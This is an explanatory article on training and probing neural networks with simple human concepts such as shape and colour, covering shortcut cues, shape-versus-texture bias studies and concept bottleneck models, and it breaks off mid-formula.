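# Training neural networks on simple human concepts such as shape and colour, as a basis for explaining their decisions

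## What is a concept in a neural network, and why explain decisions with simple ones?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic are learned from examples during training, not chosen by engineers. A network can therefore recognise animals or tumours with high accuracy even though nobody, including its builders, can say why it gave a particular answer. Research on concept-based explanation tries to explain these answers in words people understand. A *concept* is a property a person can name and recognise across many different inputs, such as "red" or "square", and a *concept basis* is the set of concepts someone wants to use to explain a model's decisions. Researchers hope that if a network represents "red" as people mean it, even in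 unfamiliar images, people can use that word to explain its decisions.

### A network and nine kinds of image

In one example, each image shows one shape (a square, a circle or a triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue), giving nine combinations. The task is to accept images that are both red and square and reject the other eight combinations.

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function (a common choice turns negative sums into zero). Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one number, which means "accept" if it is high enough. The numbers a layer computes for an image are the layer's *representation* of that image. A layer with 500 units produces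 500 numbers, so it represents each image as a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's *latent space*.

Training starts from random weights. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct verdicts, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The labels here are only "accept" and "reject". They don't specify colour or shape, and any set of weights that produces the correct verdicts satisfies the training objective.

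Suppose the training images include no red circles and no red triangles. The training data then shows the correct answer for the other seven combinations of shape and colour but not for these two, so four different rules fit it perfectly, and one of them is "accept if red". A network that followed this rule would make no mistakes on new images of the seven familiar kinds but would accept every red circle. Researchers call data from the same source as the training set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and data from elsewhere out-of-distribution. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, hold that current machine learning can be relied on only for i.i.d. data, whereas people use concepts and causal relations to carry knowledge into new situations. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier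 that had learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

### What "the network has the concept red" can mean

Philosophers have several theories of concepts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses an undemanding one, in which having a concept means having certain abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension (everything that falls under it) from its meaning, which for a network includes some of the inferences that go with the concept, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. People train and test networks with examples, which supply only part of an extension and can fit more than one concept. A thousand red squares, for instance, are examples of both "red" and "not green".

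For a network to have a concept, its internal state must at least carry information about the corresponding property. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science speak of representation, points out that a state carries such information whenever it and the property depend on each other statistically. Raw pixels meet this requirement, and so do signals from the retina, which contain the identity of the objects in view but in a form that takes much further processing to extract. The review therefore treats a usable format as a separate matter. The usual test for one is whether a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds its inputs, can read off the property.

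A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's representation. To probe for red, a researcher freezes the network, runs images through it that people have labelled red or not red, records the numbers $h$ at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the red images and negative for the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on images it was not trained on. High accuracy shows that red can be read from that layer, but not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays a warning that a complex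 probe may pick out features the network itself never uses, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

The weights $w$ of a linear probe form a vector that points from the not-red side of the boundary to the red side. This is a *concept direction*, a direction in latent space along which the concept increases. The best-known version is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the method step by step. The network is split at some layer, so that the lower part turns an image $x$ into activations $g(x)$ and the upper part turns activations into an output. A linear classifier is trained to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and the vector $v$ is perpendicular to its boundary. The test is whether the probability of a class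 rises when the upper part receives $g(x) + \varepsilon v$ instead of $g(x)$, with a small $\varepsilon$. For the nine-image network, moving the activations towards red should raise the score of a green square.

A concept can also occupy a region. *Spaces in the Brain* summarises Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that human categories are convex regions of a conceptual space whose domains include colour, shape, size and weight. A region $S$ is convex if the straight line between any two of its points $x$ and $y$ stays inside it, meaning that every point $t x + (1-t) y$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 is also in $S$. The red side of a linear probe's boundary is convex. The overlap of any two convex regions is also convex, because a line between two points of the overlap stays inside both regions. So if "red" and "square" are convex, "red and square" is too, although "red or square" may not be.

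Jensen (2025), writing for the Technical University of Denmark, reported that researchers there had found convexity to be "surprisingly common in deep networks" and had published the result that year in *Nature Communications*. An earlier preprint, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. The team took pairs of inputs to which a network gave the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations, fed those points through the remaining layers and counted how many still received that class. To follow curved data more closely, a second measure links each point to its ten nearest neighbours and counts how much of the shortest path between two members of a class stays inside it. Networks for images, sound, text, body movement and blood-cell pictures all scored well above the level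 expected from random labels, and further training on a specific task generally raised the scores.

This establishes less about "red" than the headline result suggests, because the regions belonged to whole classes, such as ImageNet's thousand object categories, and nobody measured simple properties on their own. In the last layer, the straight-line version of convexity holds by mathematical necessity, so only the earlier layers are informative. Classes that were more convex before the specialised training tended to be recognised better afterwards, but the correlations were 0.22 and 0.24, which leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) also found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behavioural data, in one family of image models. However,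 convexity doesn't show that a region matches its label, since a region labelled "wolf" could be perfectly convex and still collect photographs of snow.

A network's activations can contain a readable direction or a tidy region for a concept even when its decision doesn't depend on that concept. For example, a network trained on the easier rule "accept if square" may well still encode colour where a probe would find it, yet repainting the shape would never change the decision. Several philosophers therefore define representation partly by whether the network actually uses the information. Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts: the activations correlate with the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The third criterion can help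 explain mistakes. If a network should reject green squares but accepts one after an experimenter replaces its activations with those of a red square, it has in a sense mistaken green for red, which explains the error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria, though it keeps conditions close to the other two.

Finally, the concept may not carry over to new contexts. For example, the training images might all show bright shapes on a white background. A direction that separates red from green and blue in those images, and that the network uses to decide, could track something else in a dim photograph or on a red background. Only tests in conditions absent from training can reveal this.

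An explanation in words, such as "rejected because it is square but not red", needs most of these properties. A *faithful explanation* names what actually determined the model's output, so the network must have used its colour value. The value must also match the ordinary meaning of "red" in the image being explained, even if the image is unfamiliar, or the explanation will mislead readers. Finally, someone must be able to read the value from the network. Representing a concept as a single direction or a convex region makes it easier to read, combine and edit, but a concept with a more awkward geometry could in principle support an equally true explanation.

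### The case for simple concepts

The most common alternative for image models is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most for an output. The popular method LIME greys out patches of the image to find which ones affect the classification. Heatmaps show where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess which property the network used. In the nine images, colour and shape occupy the same place, so a map that highlights the red square looks much the same whether the network relied on redness, squareness or both. Each heatmap of this kind also covers only one image, as Holmberg and colleagues observe, whereas a concept found in the representation can describe the model's behaviour in general.

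Simple concepts can also be combined, so six words, three for shape and three for colour, are enough to describe nine kinds of image. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, thirty words would describe a thousand. The number of possible rules grows even faster. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to sort the nine combinations into accepted and rejected, and each can be stated using the same six words with "and", "or" and "not". Lee and colleagues see this as a natural link between learning and logic, since a reasoning program can take concepts from a network and apply rules to them. In one example from their survey, a knowledge base contains the rule that anything that is both a long train and a freight train is a long freight train. Finding those two concepts in a network's activations explains the conclusion that something is a long freight train.

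Simple concepts are also easy to check. Almost anyone can judge whether the shape in an image is red, without training in machine learning or knowledge of the task, and can therefore see when the network's value for "red" is wrong. However, people do not always agree, even about colour. Räz discusses work by Zaslavsky and colleagues on how languages divide a standard chart of colour chips, and the languages differ mainly in how many colour terms they have. What counts as "red" therefore depends on the group of speakers, and shades near the boundary will always be open to dispute.

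The same concepts can serve many tasks. If the rule changed to "accept if blue or round", the explanation would need no new concepts. Räz notes that ordinary image models also reuse concepts. Fur, paws and eyes help to recognise both cats and dogs, and a network trained to classify scenes apparently acquired an "airplane" detector that served for both airfields and hangars. In a well-known account of such networks, early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers combine these into parts such as ears, and the last layer combines the parts into animals. Räz treats this account as still needing verification, but if it is right, simple concepts are a sensible place to start because the network builds all its other concepts from them.

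### The argument from AI safety

Some researchers also want AI systems to have human-like concepts for safety reasons. "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", a 2015 workshop paper by Kaj Sotala whose abstract the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, argues that an advanced autonomous system may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights. Nobody can define these formally, so programmers cannot write them in, and the system will have to acquire them some other way. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, a system built to use similar criteria might arrive at similar concepts.

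In September 2016, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) profiled a project along these lines, for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, recommended $20,000. According to the project summary, AI systems must understand human values in order to respect them, and understanding them requires concepts similar to those humans have. Sotala planned to apply deep learning to "moral concepts", the concepts people use to define their values.

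Sotala's online essay *Concept Safety* (2015) adds a conjecture about why this might work. There may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and different learners would then tend to find it. In the discussion below the essay, Sotala added that the best organisation must also be the same for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution must have brought the brain close to it. He thought the first condition was probably not literally true. As a fallback, he suggested training the system so that a classifier fitted to human brain activity could also pick out concepts in the machine's representation. The main obstacles listed in the workshop paper's abstract are that human thought depends on having a body and retains vestiges of evolution, that concepts are partly social, and that someone must find a way to compare a machine's concepts with a person's.

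Rane and colleagues later made the argument in academic form, holding that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values. In one of their examples, a young child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still not agree on how, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

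"Red" and "square" are far simpler concepts than "rights", so they are only a partial test of whether human concepts can be instilled in a network and verified. Failure with these would be a bad sign for the harder concepts, but success would leave most of the obstacles Sotala describes unresolved.

### What the case assumes

The case for explaining decisions with simple concepts rests on five premises. First, networks must form such concepts on their own or be able to learn them. AI Impacts, in *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, calls it an open question how far networks learn concepts that people could understand. Second, the value labelled "red" must mean red, even in new combinations and settings. Third, decisions must depend on the named concepts. Designers can try to build this in, as with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and compute the decision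 from those predictions. Fourth, the vocabulary of concepts must be rich enough for the task, although a network may succeed through concepts that people lack. Fifth, the explanations must help people do something better, such as noticing when the model is wrong.

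## Do networks learn shape and colour without being taught?

Suppose every square in a training set is red, every circle is blue, and the labels only distinguish the two groups. A network can then classify every training image by colour alone or by shape alone, and only a red circle or a blue square will show which rule it learned. If it groups the red circle with the squares, it used colour, and "because it is square" would be a false explanation of its decisions, even if a probe could still detect shape in its representation.

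### Which cue decides the output

A *cue* is a property of an image that helps to predict its label. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned the red-square puzzle into an experiment with dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes, to which they added colour. Imagine a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns. The training images filled only its diagonal, so colour 1 always came with shape 1 and label 1, and so on. The team treated scale and orientation in the same way, which gave four cues that each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they tested the network on every combination and graded the same answers once for each cue. With only colour and shape, and three values of each, the colour score is

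$$\text{colour score} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3} P(\text{answer } c \mid \text{colour } c,\ \text{shape } s)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the network answers $c$ when it is given colour $c$ and shape $s$. The shape score uses the probability that it answers $s$ instead. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape agree in three of the nine cells.

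All three kinds of network tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (which slides small filters across the image) and a vision transformer (which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other). Each scored close to 100% for colour, and the result held over ten random starting points. Without colour in the set of matched cues, the networks relied most on scale. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, ahead of gender and age.

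Scimeca and colleagues explain this by how complicated each cue is to compute. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, at different widths and recorded how many weights it needed to memorise each cue's labels with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. Earlier theoretical work had argued that randomly chosen weights produce a function $f$ with a probability of at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $a$ positive. Simple functions would then fill far more of the space of possible weights, and training would be more likely to end in one. To check this, the team disturbed the weights of networks that classified by shape and retrained them on the diagonal images. After larger disturbances, the networks drifted back to classifying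 by colour. The fit isn't perfect, since shape solutions withstood disturbance better than scale solutions even though scale needed fewer weights. The weight count also measures simplicity only for one family of networks, and a person might find "square" no harder than "red".

### Whether the losing cue survives

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined the network's internal representations as well as its answers. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, filled with one of ten textures (repeating surface patterns, such as stripes). They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks, and then fitted linear probes for all three properties on images where these varied independently.

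Before any training, when AlexNet's weights were still random, a probe could read colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer, shape less well and texture least well. Training the network to recognise one of these properties made that property easier to read and the other two harder, though the probe still read them better than chance.

When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be read from the trained network almost perfectly, but shape much less accurately. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read. In each case, the same feature had also been easier to read from the untrained network, which suggests a way to guess which cue a network will use before training it.

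An easy cue can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which depended on whether two digits differed. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy cue agreed only 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, and non-linear probes recovered the hard cue little better than less powerful linear ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up, reports that the order of learning and a feature's position also affect how networks represent features.

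Networks do learn colour and shape without being taught, but there is no guarantee that both will remain readable. If the training data always pairs particular colours with particular shapes, the concept the network doesn't need may fade, making it harder to detect with a probe fitted afterwards. Labelling the concepts doesn't remove the ambiguity if they always occur together.

### Children's shape bias and DeepMind's test

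Children face a similar puzzle when they learn words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit, and the linguist can't tell which from one example. Developmental psychologists have tested how children choose between possible meanings by showing them an object with a made-up name and asking which other objects share the name. Children tend to extend the name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. This *shape bias* is larger in older children than in younger ones, and largest in adults.

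Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave a version of this test to Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object category (*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Each trial used three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork (the shape match) and a silver guitar capo (the colour match). The team compared the network's representations of the pictures and gave the first object the label of whichever match was closer to it. The shape match was closer in 68% of trials with objects borrowed from a child-development laboratory and in 97% of trials with pictures of everyday objects from the web.

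Differences in training data can explain the apparent contradiction with the experiments in which colour beat shape. In the diagonal images, colour predicted the label perfectly. In ImageNet, many categories contain objects of several colours, so a network that used colour alone would mislabel many training images. The cue a network uses therefore depends on both how easy it is to compute and how well it predicts the training labels.

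*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* (Barrett and Ritter, 2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a bias towards shape "rather than colour or texture", but the triples compared shape only with colour. The post reports that the bias grew during early training and that its strength varied with the random starting weights, even between networks that classified equally well. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another that differs only in its starting weights.

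### Does texture beat shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify *cue conflict* images, in which shape and texture point to different classes. Style transfer produced these images by combining the outlines of one photograph with the surface of another, for example to make a cat with elephant skin. The test used 1,280 such images from 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other CNNs, the share ranged from 17% to 43%.

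Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these images made the networks more likely to choose texture and people more likely to choose shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. It also included colours and small pieces of shape. The "bottle" texture, for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to outlines.

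They instead measured *feature reliance*, how much a model's accuracy falls when one kind of information is removed from the input. They took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and altered them in one of four ways. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

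| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
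| CLIP (transformer, trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On these figures, the standard ResNet-50 depends on local shape far more than on texture. But the alterations may not have been equally severe. By the team's image measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score, while nearly the same smoothing filter left 52% of the texture score. Shuffling also adds straight borders between pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so they may not be typical.

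### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that some alterations damage images more than others. It argues that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network relies on a cue and how much useful information the alteration destroyed. Separate scores for shape and texture can't correct for this because they have no common scale. For example, shifting a picture of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score, even though the cat is still easy to recognise.

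Their common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), measures how far an alteration blurs the differences between categories, without using a neural network. The researchers first convert each image into a long list of hand-designed measurements of how strongly patterns of various sizes appear in 21 regions of the picture. They then use linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to find a space of at most 15 dimensions in which the 16 categories of unaltered images lie as far apart as possible. Finally, they place the altered images in the same space, without recalculating it.

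For each set of images, they compare the spread between categories with the spread within them:

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k\,\lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad J = \frac{S_B}{S_W + \epsilon}$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of image $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average position of category $k$, which has $n_k$ images, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large $J$ means compact, well-separated categories. The index is

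$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring reduces $J$ from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75, and the fair comparison is with a shape alteration whose SDI is also 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, a smooth warping of the image, each at many strengths. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

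Matching may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. Even at one pair of settings that they had not matched for damage, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Gaussian blur also harms shape more than the edge-preserving filter does. Burgert and colleagues found that blur left 66% of the shape score and the filter left 80%, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may be due to lost shape.

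The index could also bias the result. Its measurements depend on where a pattern occurs in the picture, so warping may change them more than it hinders a network. A distortion and a blur with the same SDI would then not be equally harmful, and the comparison would exaggerate reliance on texture. Three other measures of category separation gave broadly similar trends. The study weakens the claim that these networks rely mainly on shape but doesn't establish that they rely mainly on texture.

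### Why the tests disagree

The scoring of cue-conflict tests has problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that it reports only the ratio of shape to texture answers, so a network that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also limits answers to a preselected set of categories, so a network that answers "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if rabbit isn't on the list. When all of ImageNet's labels were allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, and recognised neither in most images.

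Kim and colleagues built a test that shows each cue by itself, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking, so second place scores 1/2. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The even split may partly reflect the choice of categories, since the team selected cues that both people and networks could recognise and aimed for a balance between them.

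The tests can all be accurate and still give different results for the same network. Suppose a network recognises a cat equally well from its outline or its fur, but follows the fur whenever the two conflict. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images would be 0%. Removing either cue from an ordinary photograph wouldn't change its accuracy, so a suppression test would find no reliance on outline or fur. Shown either cue alone, it would still recognise the cat. Cue-conflict tests measure which cue the network follows when the two conflict, suppression tests measure which cues it needs, and single-cue tests measure which cues it can use.

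None of these results shows what the network represents internally. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work by Hermann and Kornblith, who found that probes could decode shape more easily than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained network, even though such networks usually classify cue-conflict images by texture. Suppression is more useful than a probe for explaining a decision, because it shows how changing the image affects the network's answer. But its scores are averages over hundreds of images, and a network that depends on shape for most photographs may still classify a particular one by its colour.

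### What training changes

The type of network does not fix any of these preferences. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because it works well on ImageNet. They had evidence from a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine information from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, yet had the right label among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's shape but made its texture useless for identifying it. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of cue-conflict decisions, up from 22%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both kinds of image and then on ordinary ones alone reached 76.7%.

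The training recipe affects how much a network relies on local shape, even when the photographs stay the same. With stronger regularisation (constraints that discourage a network from memorising its training images), more varied alterations of the training images and a longer schedule, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape instead of 28%. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite an up-to-date recipe, so architecture probably also plays some part. The subject of the images has an effect too. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical images, it depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did, while networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

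In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a teacher network to shift an ordinary image network's preference towards shape. The teacher had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. After learning partly from the teacher's outputs, the image network favoured shape more in cue-conflict tests and depended less on colour. Converting photographs to greyscale reduced its accuracy by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for a network without the teacher. It was also less accurate on normal photographs, at 69.7% against 73.9%. Kihara and colleagues call this a shift in preference, which does not necessarily mean that the network relies less on texture.

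Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny, deliberately harmful changes to an image, seems to raise shape preference on cue-conflict images more than methods designed for that purpose. But when Kim and colleagues tested it with their single-cue images, they found that it improved the recognition of neither shape nor texture.

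So far, there is little evidence that language itself, rather than the amount of data or the rest of the training, makes a network use shape as people do. CLIP, which learns to match images with their written descriptions, came closest to people in the comparison by Burgert and colleagues. It kept 76% of its accuracy without local shape, the same as the human participants. But DeiT kept 73% without learning from captions, and CLIP also learned from a much larger collection of images. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a later version of DeiT kept 93% of its accuracy under blur and CLIP kept 85%, with almost no difference between them under distortion. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape both in an open version of CLIP and in DINOv2, a large model that learns from images without text.

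## How is a network trained on labelled concepts?

A direct way to teach a network concepts is to label them in its training images. Changing the images or the training procedure without adding these labels can shift a network's preference between shape and texture, but it doesn't produce a unit whose value means "red". With concept labels, each image is marked "red: yes" or "square: no", for example, as well as "accept" or "reject", and the network learns to predict all of these labels. In a concept bottleneck model, the decision to accept or reject depends on the image only through the predicted concepts.

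### From image to concepts to decision

Computer scientists had built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained straight from image to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a recipe that can convert an ordinary network. Each training example consists of an image $x$, its concept labels $c$ and the correct answer $y$. One layer of the network gets exactly as many units as there are concepts, and training pushes each unit towards the label of one concept. If $g$ stands for the part of the network up to that layer and $f$ for the part after it, then

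$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The hats mark predictions. People need to label the concepts only in the training images, because the trained network predicts the concepts in new images.

Training uses two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss $L_C$ compares the predicted concepts with their labels, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the decision with the correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake.

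Take the task of accepting only red squares, and suppose $f$ has learned the formula

$$\text{score} = 4 \cdot \text{red} + 4 \cdot \text{square} - 6$$

The function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the score into a probability of "accept". For a dim photograph of a red square, $g$ predicts 0.2 for red and 0.9 for square. The score is $0.8 + 3.6 - 6 = -1.6$, which gives a probability of about 0.17, so the network wrongly rejects the image. The task loss is $-\ln 0.17$, or about 1.78. The two concept losses add up to about 1.71, nearly all of it from red.

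Anyone who looks at the photograph and the two concept values can see which value is wrong. In a *concept intervention*, a person replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the decision. Setting red to 1 raises the score to 1.6 and the probability to about 0.83, so the network accepts the image. Setting square to 1 instead would raise the probability only to 0.23. The formula can also be used for "what if" explanations. For example, with square at 0.9, the network would have accepted the image if its value for red had been above 0.6.

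An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the thing that value describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its diagnosis, but reducing the swelling itself wouldn't cure the arthritis.

The design assumes that, once the concepts $c$ are known, the image $x$ contains no further information about the answer $y$. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this condition as $y \perp x \mid c$ in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models. If the rule also depended on size, a formula that used only the values for red and square could not follow it, even if those values were accurate.

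### Three ways to train the two parts

*Independent* training fits $g$ to the images and their concept labels, and separately fits $f$ to the true concept labels and the correct answers. $f$ receives the outputs of $g$ only after training. Because $f$ was trained only on zeros and ones, an uncertain prediction from $g$, such as 0.6, is unlike any input in its training data.

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it and then trains $f$ on the concept values that $g$ predicts. This lets $f$ adjust to consistent patterns in those predictions. For instance, if red images usually get a value of 0.6, $f$ can learn to treat 0.6 as a clear sign of red. This is a drawback when a person corrects a value to 1, because $f$ rarely received that value in training.

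*Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ runs over the images and $j$ over the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept part. For the dim red square, the concept part adds 1.71 to the total when $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.017 when $\lambda = 0.01$, while the task loss stays at 1.78. With a small $\lambda$, training can change what the "red" unit responds to whenever that improves the decisions. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network, and a very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

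Knab and colleagues associate both joint and sequential training with leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. They consider independent training usually the best choice for limiting leakage and for interventions, although it may require concept labels to train both parts. None of the three schemes has become the standard.

### The original bird and knee experiments

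Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. The first was to identify the species of birds in 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the CUB collection. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black. The second was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays. The 10 concepts for this task included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also use to grade knees.

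The X-rays had individual concept labels. Each bird photograph had labels from only one crowdworker, and these were unreliable, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", the team gave that label to all of them.

The table compares the three bottlenecks with a standard network trained without concepts. The team fitted linear probes to the standard network to measure how well people could read concepts from it. The knee columns give root-mean-square errors, a typical size of error that weights large mistakes heavily. The grade error is in grades, and the concept error is in standard deviations.

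| | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts | Knees: grade error | Knees: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other schemes. The concepts were easier to read from networks trained on them than from the standard network, which is a reason to label concepts in advance if people already know which ones they want.

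Concept labels can also reduce the number of images a network needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the simple case in which the concepts and the answer are both weighted sums of the inputs plus random noise. As the number of training examples grows, the errors of the two approaches satisfy

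$$\frac{E_{\text{bottleneck}}}{E_{\text{standard}}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

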